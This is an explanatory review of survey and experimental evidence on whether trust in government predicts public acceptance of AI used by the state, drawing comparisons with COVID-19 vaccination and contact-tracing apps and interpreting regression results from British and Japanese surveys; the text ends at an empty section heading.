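# Does trust in government predict public acceptance of AI used by the state?

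## What trust, acceptance and state use of AI mean, and two rival predictions

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who qualifies for a child allowance, match jobseekers with vacancies, look for tax fraud and forecast crime. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) lists these uses and notes that, unlike with commercial AI, a public authority is often the only provider and its decisions are binding. Whether people accept such systems may therefore depend on what they think of the authority. People who trusted their government were more willing to take COVID-19 vaccines and install contact-tracing apps, so they might also be more willing to accept its AI. Some researchers expect the reverse, because people who distrust officials have more reason to want AI to replace them.

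Research on this question is recent. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. More than half dated from 2023 or 2024, and only 21 dealt with public administration. The review found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, so the terms need defining before results can be compared.

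State-deployed AI means AI or automated decision systems that public bodies use to serve, assess, police or govern people. Examples include a chatbot that helps people fill in a passport form and a score that judges consult when deciding bail. Older programs that only follow fixed rules also count, because a person whose benefit stops may be unable to tell which kind of program stopped it.

### Trust in government, and whether government deserves it

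Trust in government is a person's stated confidence that the national government or its agencies will act competently and in the public interest. Researchers usually measure it with a single question. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asks "how much do you trust the national government?" on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). It counts 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 40% of adults across 33 member countries had high or moderately high trust in 2025, and 43% had low or no trust. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, offers only two answers, "tend to trust" and "tend not to trust", so its percentages are not interchangeable with the OECD's.

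The word "government" is a bigger problem than the scale, because people trust some public institutions more than others. When the OECD asked about institutions separately, 63% trusted the police, 54% the courts, 46% local government and 45% the national civil service. In France, trust in local government was 30 percentage points higher than trust in the national government. Someone can despise the cabinet and still think well of the tax office. If the tax office runs the AI, a question about the cabinet may be the wrong one to ask.

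Answers also mix judgements of the people in power with judgements of the system. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, uses an older distinction between specific support, which is satisfaction with the present authorities and their results, and diffuse support, which is a deeper attachment to the institutions. A change of government can quickly shift specific support while leaving diffuse support largely unchanged.

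A low-trust state is a country where roughly a third of adults or fewer say they trust the national government. Chile (26%) and Latvia (27%) qualify in the OECD's survey. The United States did not take part in that survey, but it also qualifies. An American non-profit asked the same question there in spring 2026 and got 27%, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*.

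Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is about whether an institution deserves to be trusted, regardless of how much people trust it. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, divide it into ability (competence at the job), benevolence (concern for the people affected) and integrity (honesty and accountability). An agency can work on all three, but it cannot control whether people trust it more as a result, and trust can be slow to respond. In Greece, the share of people who tended to trust the government fell to 7% in 2012. The state has since repaired its finances and cut processing times for several services, but the share never again rose above 37% in the Eurobarometer series, which runs to 2023.

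People can also trust a body that is failing them, so more trust is not always better. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Trust* (Fink-Hafner and Kaišić, 2025) cites political scientists who think sceptical trust serves democracy well. It also cites critics who say regulators tend to narrow "trustworthy AI" to mean AI whose risks are acceptable.

### Acceptance, uptake and people who cannot refuse

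Acceptance is a stated attitude, either support for a use of AI or willingness to tolerate it. Uptake is what people or organisations do, such as using a service, filing an appeal or complying with a rule. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) measured acceptance in the United Kingdom and Japan by asking people how far they would support "AI performing simple routine tasks in public administration", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and then asking the same about complex tasks. British respondents averaged 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones; the Japanese averages were 3.08 and 2.75. Direct experience of government AI is still rare, so few respondents can have had much basis for their answers.

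Low acceptance of a commercial product normally means low uptake, but the state can impose a system on people whether or not they accept it. Smith and colleagues describe how Revenue NSW, the tax and fines agency of New South Wales in Australia, automated the seizure of unpaid debts from bank accounts. The number of seizure orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. In 2018 the agency added a machine-learning model that uses more than 20 attributes, including age, address and the amount owed, to identify vulnerable debtors and exempt them from automatic seizure. Debtors did not sign up for either system, so the number of people processed does not measure acceptance.

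Gills and Oluwalowo (2026), in *Compelled But Not Cooperative*, call this the opt-out paradox. In interviews with 35 people about AI in government services, they found that distrust made people more guarded and resistant in their dealings with the state, but did not make them disengage. Thirty-five interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest looking at complaints, appeals and withheld information when a service is compulsory. The number of users is more informative when people have a choice. Estonians can vote online or on paper, and Chen et al. (2026), in *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, cite research in which high institutional trust drives use of the online option.

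### Trust transfer and substitution

Trust transfer is the prediction that trust or distrust in government carries over to the AI it uses. Hardly anyone can inspect a fraud-detection model, so people judge the organisation behind it. Pickering and colleagues describe trust in government as a "reservoir of goodwill". Citizens who think the government is competent and well-meaning give a new system the benefit of the doubt and wait for results, while those who don't may see it as another move by unaccountable officials.

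On this account, transfer should matter most where people are least certain about the technology. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with a survey about a government AI system. They found that trust in the administrative process, in local government and in political leaders was each associated with trust in the system. The outcome they measured was trust in the AI, which is close to acceptance but not the same.

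Two results would count against trust transfer. Trusting and distrusting people might accept state-deployed AI equally, or people might rate the same system the same whether a trusted or a distrusted agency runs it.

The opposite prediction, substitution, is that people who distrust officials welcome AI as a replacement for them. For a survey of 1,115 people in Germany, König hypothesized that the higher a person's political support, the lower their support for AI in government and politics. König reasons that satisfied citizens see little need to change how decisions are made, while dissatisfied ones may welcome a change. The argument also depends on the often unstated assumption that people see AI as independent of the officials they distrust.

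Opinion polls sometimes seem to support substitution. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported a poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, run by Spain's IE University, in which a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. In a later IE University survey, about half of Europeans favoured giving parliamentary seats to an AI. König warns that the question combined this idea with a cut in the number of parliamentarians, so some people may simply have wanted a smaller parliament. A survey would count against substitution if it named both the official and the AI and found distrustful people no keener on the AI than anyone else.

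The two predictions can both hold because they often answer different questions. Trust transfer is usually about whether to use AI at all, such as whether a benefits office should bring in a system. Substitution is about whether the AI or a particular human should do a task, such as whether the system or the caseworker should decide a claim. Suppose a citizen who trusts the government rates the caseworker 8 out of 10 and the AI 6, while a citizen who distrusts it rates the caseworker 2 and the AI 4. Trust transfer holds because the trusting citizen rates the AI higher than the distrusting one does, and substitution holds because only the distrusting citizen prefers the AI to the caseworker. This can happen whenever trust raises people's opinion of officials more than it raises their opinion of the AI.

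König's hypothesis is the stronger claim that distrustful people support AI more in absolute terms than trusting people do. On any single question, this and trust transfer cannot both be true. Which one holds probably depends on who people think controls the AI. A citizen who believes that a corrupt minister can adjust the algorithm has no reason to prefer it to the minister's clerk.

### Four things "predicts" can mean

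The claim that trust predicts acceptance can refer to either of two relations. The individual-level relation is that people with more trust accept AI more than less trusting people in the same country. The country-level relation is that countries with more trusting populations show higher average acceptance. One can hold without the other. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that trusting individuals tended to be more optimistic about government AI, but that high-trust countries were not necessarily more optimistic than low-trust ones. This can happen if something else, such as a country's experience with digital services, determines the national average, while trusting people within each country are still more optimistic than that average.

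A third meaning is causal, that acceptance would rise if trust rose. Neither relation is enough to establish this, partly because views about AI can also affect trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave British respondents short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services and varied the content. Descriptions that stressed efficiency gains from AI raised trust in government. Descriptions in which nobody could assess, reverse or challenge the AI's role lowered it sharply. A survey taken at one moment will therefore pick up influence in both directions.

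Finally, "predicts" can refer to uptake, meaning whether people use the AI, rather than whether they accept it. Someone may tell a pollster that they oppose a tax chatbot, then use it the following week because the phone line is busy.

### How to read a regression

Most of the survey evidence consists of regression coefficients. A regression estimates how one quantity differs when another differs, while holding other quantities, called control variables, constant. The coefficient is the size of that difference. In the British data of Pickering and colleagues, trust in government has a coefficient of 0.134 for support of AI in simple tasks. Each extra point on their seven-point trust scale goes with 0.134 points more support on the five-point scale, among people alike in age, sex, education, ideology, appetite for risk and trust in other people. The difference in support between people with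 the lowest and highest trust is therefore about 0.8 points, compared with 0.45 points between people with and without a university degree.

Controls matter because a confounder, a third factor that influences both trust and acceptance, can create a link between them or hide one. In the OECD's data, for example, older people trust the national government slightly more than younger people do but are much more sceptical of its AI. Among those aged 50 and over, 41% expected none of six good outcomes from it, compared with 24% of those under 30. A comparison that ignored age would therefore tend to understate the link between trust and acceptance.

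A mediator, by contrast, lies on the path from cause to effect. For example, trust in government may lead someone to believe that AI is beneficial, and that belief may lead them to support its use. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

Mediation and confounding would both shrink the trust coefficient when other attitudes are added to the model. When Pickering and colleagues added three attitudes to their British model (fear of AI, belief in its benefits, and confidence that one knows how it can help), the coefficient fell from 0.134 to 0.063. The first figure is the better estimate of trust's effect if those attitudes are mediators, but the second is better if they are confounders, perhaps because some people are optimistic about both government and technology. For complex tasks the coefficient fell from 0.096 to 0.040, which is too small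 to distinguish from zero in a sample of 987. One survey cannot show which explanation is right, and both may well be partly right.

### Measurement overlap

The wording of survey questions is a further problem. To measure optimism about government AI, the OECD asked people to think about how agencies could use AI and then asked "how confident are you that government agencies will achieve the following outcomes", which included protecting personal information and treating people fairly. Without the mention of AI, this is very nearly a question about trust in government. Elsewhere in the same survey, the OECD asks whether a public agency would use personal data only for legitimate purposes, and it treats the answer as one driver of trust in government.

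A question about government AI may partly measure trust in government itself, a problem called measurement overlap. Answers will then correlate with trust in government even if nobody's trust has carried over to a technology. The risk is greatest among people who know little about AI. Half of the OECD's respondents had only a general idea of what the term means and another 8% were not familiar with it, and the OECD cautions that many answers may reflect general trust in government and technology. The question Pickering and colleagues used is less prone to this overlap because it is about a task rather than the conduct of agencies. It still mentions public administration, though, so a respondent who dislikes the administration may rate the AI lower for that reason alone.

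## What vaccines and contact-tracing apps showed about trust

Asking people whether they would take a vaccine doesn't require mentioning the government, so measurement overlap is less of a problem than in questions about government AI. There is also far more evidence. A 2025 review, *Trust, trust repair, and public health*, covered 154 reports on whether trust predicts health behaviour, 110 of which looked at trust in government.

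### Trust and vaccination

The broadest survey took place between October 2020 and January 2021, when most people could not yet get a vaccine. Interviewers asked people how much they trusted their national government and whether they would take a free vaccine if one were available. *Trust and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jennings, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 98,166 people in 105 countries. It estimated that 54% of people who trusted their government "not at all" would take the vaccine, compared with 71% of those who trusted it "a lot", after controlling for age, sex, education, work, income and the country's level of development.

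People who trusted their government more were significantly more willing to be vaccinated in 75 of the 105 countries and significantly less willing in only one, Bosnia and Herzegovina. In the other 29, including high-trust Norway and Sweden and low-trust Serbia and Slovakia, the relation was too weak to distinguish from zero. Across countries, the share of people who trusted the government correlated at 0.49 with the share willing to be vaccinated.

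The gap of 17 percentage points is between the two ends of the trust scale. Across the whole population, the relation is modest. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 426 estimates from 67 studies, with nearly 1.5 million observations in total. The average correlation of political trust was 0.10 with vaccination and 0.11 with compliance with public health rules. If half of a population were more trusting and half less, and half of everyone accepted the vaccine, a correlation of 0.10 would mean 55% acceptance in the more trusting half and 45% in the other. Almost all of the 67 studies were observational and relied on self-reports, and none of the estimates came from Africa.

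People who tell an interviewer they would get vaccinated may not do it, so actual vaccination is a better test. *Trust in institutions affects vaccination campaign outcomes* (Leblang, Smith and Wesselbaum, 2024) compared 114 countries by the share of people who had received every prescribed dose by August 2022. It measured trust in five institutions (the national government, the courts, elections, the military and financial institutions) with interviews from 2009 to 2017, so the answers cannot reflect how governments handled the pandemic. Countries with more trust vaccinated a larger share of people, and did so faster. The relation was strong in the 21 low-income countries, weaker in the 57 middle-income ones and indistinguishable from zero in the 36 high-income ones. Controlling for vaccine supply and vaccination policy reduced the trust coefficient by 40%, so some of the relation had little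 to do with willingness.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found higher vaccination in more trusting countries when it compared only upper-middle-income and high-income ones. That comparison had no control variables, so the result may partly reflect wealth. The paper also found that trust in other people explained 16.5% of the variation in infection rates between countries, while trust in government explained only 7.4%. A "high-trust country" may therefore be one where people trust each other, but not necessarily the state. Within countries, however, Jennings and colleagues found no clear link between trust in other people and vaccination.

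Many people also accept a vaccine from a government they distrust. *Mistrust in government and COVID-19 vaccination acceptance in Nigeria* reports a 2021 survey of 1,026 people, of whom 57% did not trust the government at all and only 5% trusted it much or more. Yet 28% would take the vaccine. Even if everyone in that 5% was willing, at least four in five of the people who would take it trusted the government less than that group did.

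### Who said they would install an app

Contact-tracing apps are closer than vaccines to state-deployed AI, because they are software that handles personal data for a public body. A typical app used Bluetooth to record which other phones had been nearby. If a user later tested positive, everyone whose phone had been near theirs got an alert to isolate or get tested.

*Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann, Milsom and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States before any of those countries had a contact-tracing app. After reading a description of one, about 75% said they would probably or definitely install it. People who completely trusted their national government were 25.9 percentage points more likely to say so than people who did not trust it at all, after controlling for age, sex, country, health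 and other factors. Carrying a phone was a stronger predictor than trust, with people who always carried theirs 33.6 points more likely to say yes than people who rarely did.

The 75% is probably too high as a forecast of how many people would install the app. The survey took place in March and April 2020, during the first lockdowns, and about 40% of those who agreed to take part did not get past a comprehension check to the main questions. People who don't understand a description of an app, or don't read it carefully, are presumably less likely to install it.

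*Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing* (Touzani, Schultz and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,003 adults in France, taken in the days around the launch of the national app in June 2020. The survey asked whether it was acceptable to use mobile phones to study close contact between people during an epidemic. Only 19% answered "yes, definitely", and another 31% "yes, probably". The odds of firm support (the chance of it divided by the chance of its absence) were 2.7 times as high among people who trusted political representatives as among those who did not. If 10% of distrustful people firmly supported the app, for example, about 23% of trusting people would.

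People with more money worries were also more reluctant, even after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Governments that use AI in welfare will use it mostly on people with such worries.

### From willingness to use

Far fewer people downloaded the apps than had said they would. Touzani and colleagues collected the following figures for countries where installation was voluntary.

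| Country | Said they would accept or use an app | Downloaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 81% | 36% |
| Australia | 70% | 44% |
| United States | 55% | 21% |
| France | 50% | 3% by July 2020, about 20% by March 2021 |

The French survey covered adults who use the internet, while the download rate covers the whole population, but this difference cannot explain a fall from 50% in the survey to 3% in downloads. In Qatar, where the app was compulsory, 91% downloaded it.

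Download figures also overstate how much people used the apps. Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, surveyed 1,001 people in December 2020, three months after Britain's National Health Service (NHS) launched its app. Of those who had heard of it, 51% had downloaded and kept it, 8% had deleted it and 27% did not intend to get it. Among people with the app, 71% said contact tracing was always switched on, or 35% of the whole sample. An evaluation they cite put active use lower, at 28% of people. According to *How Identification With the Social Environment and With the Government*, 25.4 million people had Germany's app by February 2021, but users entered only 59% of positive test results, so the app could not warn anyone about the rest.

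Estonia had one of the lowest rates of contact-tracing app use, although its citizens are used to digital government. Sousa and Kalju (2022), in *Modeling Trust in COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps Using the Human-Computer Trust Scale*, report about 250,000 downloads of the national app, HOIA, by January 2021, in a country of roughly 1.3 million. Only 4.7% of the population used it that year. In their survey, 20 of the 61 people who had downloaded HOIA had never opened it. The survey is weak evidence about trust because it reached only 78 people, mostly through social media, and asked about trust in the app rather than in the government. Still, it suggests that people who are comfortable with digital services in general can ignore a particular one. A larger survey for the Estonian social affairs ministry found that the main reasons for low use were worries about privacy and security (19%) and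 doubts that the app worked (10%).

In Ireland, by contrast, a million people downloaded the contact-tracing app within 48 hours of its launch in July 2020. By November 2021 it had over 1.7 million active users, at least two-thirds of those who could have used it. In *Investigating Citizens' Acceptance of Contact Tracing Apps*, Fox, van der Werff and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 405 Irish residents before and after the launch. Belief that the government had good motives for introducing the app was by far the best predictor of trust in the app, which predicted the intention to install it. After the launch, people's earlier intentions had a direct effect on whether they intended to use the app, but trust no longer did. Trust therefore seems to have mattered mainly when people were first deciding whether to use it.

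The British survey suggests that trust in government predicts use as well as willingness, but it does not settle the question. In a second analysis of the same data, *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*, Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues (2022) found that people who trusted the government, the NHS and the companies involved also trusted the app more, and that people without the app trusted it less. Of those who did not intend to download it, 27% said they did not trust the people who built it. But respondents had already decided about the app when they were surveyed, and some may have come to trust it because they used it and nothing bad happened.

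### Health bodies and politicians

Trust in health institutions predicted vaccine acceptance more strongly than trust in political institutions did. In late 2021, Jennings and colleagues ran a second survey, of about 9,400 people in Argentina, Brazil, Croatia, France, Germany, India and Spain. They asked separately about trust in health institutions (the World Health Organization and the national health service) and political ones (parliament, parties and the government). The odds of being vaccinated or willing to be were 16.3 times as high among people with the most trust in health institutions as among those with the least. For political institutions, they were 3.7 times as high. If half of the least trusting people accepted vaccination, these ratios would imply acceptance of 94% and 79% among the most trusting. In a model that included both kinds of trust and trust in the media, political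 trust no longer had a significant effect.

Political trust may still have mattered. It correlates with trust in health bodies at about 0.5, and people may trust the health service partly because they trust the government, in which case political trust affects vaccination through health trust. The comparison may also overstate the importance of trust in health bodies. By late 2021 the World Health Organization and national health services were the main advocates of vaccination, so people who had refused a vaccine had an obvious reason to say they distrusted these bodies.

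Devine and colleagues found a similar pattern across many more studies. Vaccination had a correlation of 0.18 with trust in public health authorities and 0.07 with trust in government. The order reversed for compliance with rules, which had a correlation of 0.12 with trust in government and a non-significant 0.06 with trust in health authorities. The French app survey fits this too. Trust in politicians was associated with firm support for phone tracing, while trust in doctors was associated only with the milder "yes, probably". One reason may be that 93% of the French respondents trusted doctors, so this trust varied too little to predict much. Another may be that people see a vaccine as a matter for doctors, and rules and tracking as a matter for the state. If the second reason is right, government AI is likely to resemble rules and tracking more than the vaccine.

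The effect of trust also depends on what the trusted person recommends. In Brazil, where President Bolsonaro was openly sceptical of the vaccines, people who trusted political institutions were less willing to be vaccinated. Devine and colleagues found that trust in President Trump was associated with less vaccination and compliance in the United States, although trust in other American institutions was generally associated with more. When people cannot judge a measure themselves, they seem to adopt the view of someone they trust. If a trusted leader attacked government AI, trusting citizens could therefore become more hostile to it than distrustful ones.

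### How far the comparison with state AI holds

The comparison with AI is stronger than it may look because some contact-tracing apps were automated systems that told people what to do on behalf of the state. The NHS app sent self-isolation notices without an official reviewing them, and more than 600,000 people received one in a week in July 2021. The shortcut explanation should also apply to AI, as trust transfer assumes.

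Vaccines and contact-tracing apps are an imperfect comparison for state AI because people could refuse them, while taxpayers cannot opt out of a tax agency's risk score. But some evidence suggests that trust matters more for people's attitudes when they have less choice. Altmann and colleagues also asked about a version of the app that phone companies would install automatically and users could remove. Support fell to 68%, and the link between trust and support became stronger. People with less trust in government also preferred voluntary installation, so Altmann and colleagues concluded that only governments with fairly high trust could use automatic installation. *Distrustful Complacency and the COVID-19 Vaccine* cites a study in which people imagined a smallpox outbreak. Those who distrusted their government were more likely to oppose quarantine and compulsory vaccination, especially if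 they expected it to abuse its powers or treat some groups unfairly.

The third piece of evidence comes from Israel, which ran a compulsory tracing system and a voluntary one at the same time. From March 2020 its internal security agency, which normally works against terrorism and espionage, tracked the whole population's phones to find people who had been near a known case. Israelis could also choose to install a tracing app called Protector. Golan, Satran and Bord (2025), in *An individual's trust in government is a major determinant in the decision*, surveyed 741 adults about both systems in July 2020. Although the title refers to trust in government, they measured trust in the healthcare system. That trust correlated at 0.35 with approval of the compulsory tracking and at 0.01 with having downloaded the voluntary app.

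Golan and colleagues emphasise an indirect path, in which trusting people approved more of the tracking and people who approved of it were more likely to have the app. That path may exist, but trusting people were, overall, no more likely than others to have downloaded Protector. Smartphone ownership may have hidden a link between trust and downloads, since many ultra-Orthodox Jews do not use smartphones and could not have installed the app whatever they thought of the health service. With that caveat, the Israeli result suggests that trust should predict whether people approve of a compulsory AI system. Download figures from voluntary apps are a poor guide to whether people will accept systems the state imposes.

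Vaccines and apps also offered people a benefit. In the survey by Altmann and colleagues, 68% gave protecting family and friends as a reason to install the app, and a Nigerian who thought the government was hopeless could still want protection from the virus. A model used to detect benefit fraud offers nothing comparable to the person it flags. Distrustful people would have one less reason to accept it, which should widen the gap in acceptance between them and trusting people. But trusting people who expect the system to cost them money may also oppose it, which would narrow the gap. The health evidence cannot show which effect is larger.

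The emergency affected the relation between trust and acceptance less than one might expect. Devine and colleagues found that the correlation between trust and vaccination barely changed over the first 17 months of the pandemic, and Altmann and colleagues found almost no link between a region's death rate and support for the app. The emergency probably matters more for the overall level of acceptance. Israelis who felt more threatened by COVID-19 approved more of the compulsory tracking, and a welfare agency that wants to score claimants can't use an epidemic to justify it. In the five-country survey, the most common objection to the app, raised by 42% of respondents, was that government surveillance might continue after the epidemic. People with less trust in government were more likely to raise this objection, and a permanent system would be designed to continue.

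People who have never heard of a system cannot refuse it or complain about it, so trust will have little effect on what they do. Britain's government promoted the NHS app to the whole country, yet only 19.5% of the people Dowthwaite and colleagues surveyed understood that it sent isolation notices automatically. Far fewer people will know about a risk score used inside a benefits office. If a pollster describes the score to people who hadn't heard of it, measurement overlap may make the correlation between trust and acceptance higher than it was for vaccines.

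As with health bodies, trust in the agency that runs an AI system may predict acceptance better than trust in the government as a whole. The finding about health bodies led Altmann and colleagues to suggest that governments consider handing contact tracing to a reputable, transparent health authority at arm's length from ministers. That advice is harder to follow outside health. A distrusted government could leave vaccination to doctors, whom almost everyone in the French survey trusted, but no equally trusted profession acts as an intermediary between citizens and the tax office or the police.

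Health measures provide the least evidence about substitution, because a vaccine does not replace an official. But officials also traced contacts themselves, by telephoning people and asking where they had been. Dowthwaite and colleagues cite American research in which people preferred an app for its privacy, convenience and accuracy. That preference would support substitution only if it was stronger among people who distrusted the officials making the calls.

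## Surveys within countries: do people who trust government accept its AI?

People who trust their government are somewhat more willing to see it use AI, at least in the United Kingdom and Japan. Few surveys besides the OECD's multi-country one have asked the same people separately about trust in government and about AI used by the state. The most detailed evidence comes from Pickering and colleagues, who asked British and Japanese adults the same questions.

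### The British and Japanese surveys

Online panels in both countries answered the questions in November 2024. The analysis includes only the 987 of 1,322 British respondents and 2,157 of 2,611 Japanese respondents who answered every question it needed. Those left out may well include many people with no opinion about AI. Respondents rated their trust in government from 1 to 7, and their support for AI in simple and in complex administrative tasks from 1 to 5.

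The table gives the coefficient for trust in government. The basic model has only the background controls, such as age and education, and the fuller model adds the three attitudes to AI. The figure in brackets is six times the coefficient, which is the difference in support between the least and most trusting people.

| Country and task | Basic model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| UK, simple tasks | 0.134 (0.80 points) | 0.063 (0.38 points) |
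| UK, complex tasks | 0.096 (0.58 points) | 0.040 (0.24 points) |
| Japan, simple tasks | 0.076 (0.46 points) | 0.047 (0.28 points) |
| Japan, complex tasks | 0.086 (0.52 points) | 0.061 (0.37 points) |

The figures in brackets make the relation look larger than it usually is, because few people are at the top of the trust scale. Average trust was 2.84 in the UK and 3.35 in Japan, both below the midpoint of 4. A more typical comparison is between people one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) below the average and people one above it. In the UK, these people have trust scores of about 1.3 and 4.4, and the basic model implies a gap of 0.42 points in their support for AI in simple tasks. Women were less supportive than men by about the same amount, 0.43 points. British respondents rated AI in complex tasks 0.49 points lower than in simple ones, a slightly larger difference.

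Expressing both trust and support in standard deviations lets us compare these results with the vaccine research. In the basic model, the coefficients for simple tasks are then 0.15 in the UK and 0.09 in Japan, and those for complex tasks fall in between. Devine and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 between political trust and vaccination. Coefficients and correlations are only roughly comparable, but trust in government seems to predict acceptance of administrative AI about as weakly as it predicted vaccination.

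Pickering and colleagues' figures don't really establish their conclusion that trust has a stronger effect in the UK than in Japan. The coefficients for simple tasks differ by 0.058, which could plausibly arise by chance in samples this large. The coefficients for complex tasks are nearly equal, and in the fuller model the Japanese one is larger.

Trust also explains little of the difference between the countries. Japanese respondents were 0.36 points more supportive of AI in simple tasks than British ones, and 0.51 points more trusting. Even with the larger British coefficient, that extra trust would account for only 0.07 points of the gap in support, about a fifth.

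All the coefficients in the table are positive. This counts against König's strong form of substitution, which would give negative coefficients. The results do not test the weaker form, a preference for AI over the official, because the questions did not mention an official.

Some of the relation may exist because the measures overlap, especially since respondents read an introduction about "uses of AI in politics" before rating the two tasks.

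### How consistent the relation is

According to the paper's abstract, trust in government "consistently predicts acceptance of administrative AI". That fairly describes the relation's direction but not its statistical significance.

Pickering and colleagues ran 16 models. Trust is significant in all eight of the models summarised in the table except the fuller model for complex tasks in the UK. The other eight use a yes-or-no outcome, where a rating of 4 or 5 counts as support. Four of them predict whether a person supports AI in at least one of the two kinds of task. In these four, trust is significant in the basic model for each country, but not once attitudes to AI are added. The remaining four predict whether a person supports AI in both kinds of task, and trust is not significant in any of them.

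A relation may exist even when a coefficient is not significant. In the basic British model, the odds of supporting AI in both kinds of task are an estimated 1.7 times as high among the most trusting people as among the least trusting. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.8 to 3.5. In Japan the estimate is 1.4, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.3. Trust might therefore make no difference to this kind of support, or it might double the odds. The coefficient is positive in all 16 models.

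The results are weaker partly because a yes-or-no outcome discards information. It treats a person who answers 1, "do not support at all", the same as a person who answers 3. If trust mostly moves people from firm opposition to indifference, it will raise average support without producing many more supporters. That would matter to a government because indifferent people are unlikely to protest against a new system or to defend it when something goes wrong. It is impossible to tell from the published results whether this is happening, but Pickering and colleagues have released their data, so another researcher could check how trust relates to each point on the support scale.

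### What attitudes to AI do to the estimate

Adding attitudes to AI to the model cuts the coefficient on trust in government by more than half in the UK, and by 38% for simple tasks and 29% for complex ones in Japan. The model without these attitudes is the better guide if they are mediators (trust shapes them, and they shape acceptance), and the model with them is better if they are confounders (they shape both trust and acceptance).

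For mediation to explain the drop, trust in government has to affect attitudes to AI, and those attitudes have to affect support. There is good evidence that attitudes and support are linked. In the British model for simple tasks, each extra point of agreement that AI has many beneficial applications goes with 0.355 points more support, over five times the coefficient for trust in government. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, also found that perceived benefits were the strongest predictor of accepting AI. People who were more ready to trust automated technology saw more benefits in it. But the survey measured trust in technology, so it cannot show whether trust in government has the same effect.

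The link between trust in government and attitudes to AI is more doubtful. Pickering and colleagues used three statements, none of which mentions government: "AI scares me", one about AI having many beneficial applications, and "I know how AI technology can help me". People who trust ministers to regulate AI might well be less afraid of it, but that trust seems less likely to teach them how AI can help them. People probably learn that from work or from using commercial products.

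An older American survey found no such link. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) tested whether people who trusted government bodies with AI were more supportive of developing it. The coefficient was −0.01 for trust in government to develop AI and 0.02 for trust in government to manage it, each with a standard error (the typical size of sampling error) of 0.03. By contrast, the paper notes, people who trusted the institutions responsible for genetically modified food and nanotechnology were more supportive of those technologies. The survey took place in June 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, and asked about AI in general rather than its use by the state. The coefficient shrank in the UK and Japan, so trust and attitudes to AI must be related to some extent there, but the American result suggests that they are not related everywhere.

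A confounder such as general optimism could explain the drop even if trust had no effect on attitudes. A third possibility is that people call AI beneficial partly because they already approve of particular uses. In that case, the fuller model controls for a consequence of support, and its estimate is too low.

Some of the drop is probably confounding, so the basic estimates are likely to be too high. The fuller ones are likely to be too low, since trust may well reduce fear of AI. The effect for simple tasks would then be between 0.4 and 0.8 points in the UK and between 0.3 and 0.5 in Japan if the models left out nothing else that matters, but they omit income and people's past dealings with public services, either of which could affect both trust and support. Surveying the same people before and after their trust changed, for example around an election, would give a better answer.

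### Surveys that combine trust and AI in one question

Many other national surveys ask whether people trust the government to use AI responsibly. The answers are useful to an agency planning a new system, but they cannot show whether trust in government predicts acceptance of its AI, because a single question measures the two together.

Australia's public-service survey is the largest of these, with 5,039 respondents. *Summary of survey results*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, reports that 42% trusted government agencies to use AI responsibly when the purpose was faster service. For personalised advice and service, 29% trusted them and 34% distrusted them. The questions were part of a wider survey on trust in Australian democracy, but the department breaks down the answers by age, sex, location, language and knowledge of AI, not by trust in government.

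In those breakdowns, trust varied widely with knowledge of AI and with age. Among people who said they knew nothing about AI, 12% trusted agencies to use it for faster service, compared with 70% of those who said they knew it very well. The figure was 58% for people aged 18 to 24 and 27% for those aged 65 and over. Low trust here does not always mean distrust, because more than a third of respondents were neutral or unsure, and people who know nothing about AI have good reason to be. Still, a study of the relation between trust in government and acceptance in Australia would need to control for age and knowledge of AI. Pickering and colleagues control for age in every model, but for self-rated understanding of AI only in the fuller ones.

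A British survey shows that people also distinguish between services. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll of more than 2,000 adults for Nesta, an innovation charity, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. People were most comfortable with AI in the National Health Service (38%) and least comfortable with it in policing and defence (28% each). Trust in the national government cannot by itself explain this ten-point gap, because a person's trust in it is the same whichever service the pollster asks about. People may trust the health service more than the police, or they may mind AI less in a hospital than in a police station, but the poll cannot show which.

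The measure of trust also affects the results. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports an American survey on support for regulating AI, not acceptance of its use by the state. Its main measure of government trust was an index that also covered matters such as the government's competence and power. The index had coefficients between 0.12 and 0.23 in four models. When the researchers replaced it with a single question about trust, the coefficients fell to 0.08 or 0.09 but remained significant. A broad index may capture more of what trust involves, but it may also pick up opinions other than trust. Some of the variation between studies of government AI may therefore come from how they measure trust.

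### What the Manchester review adds

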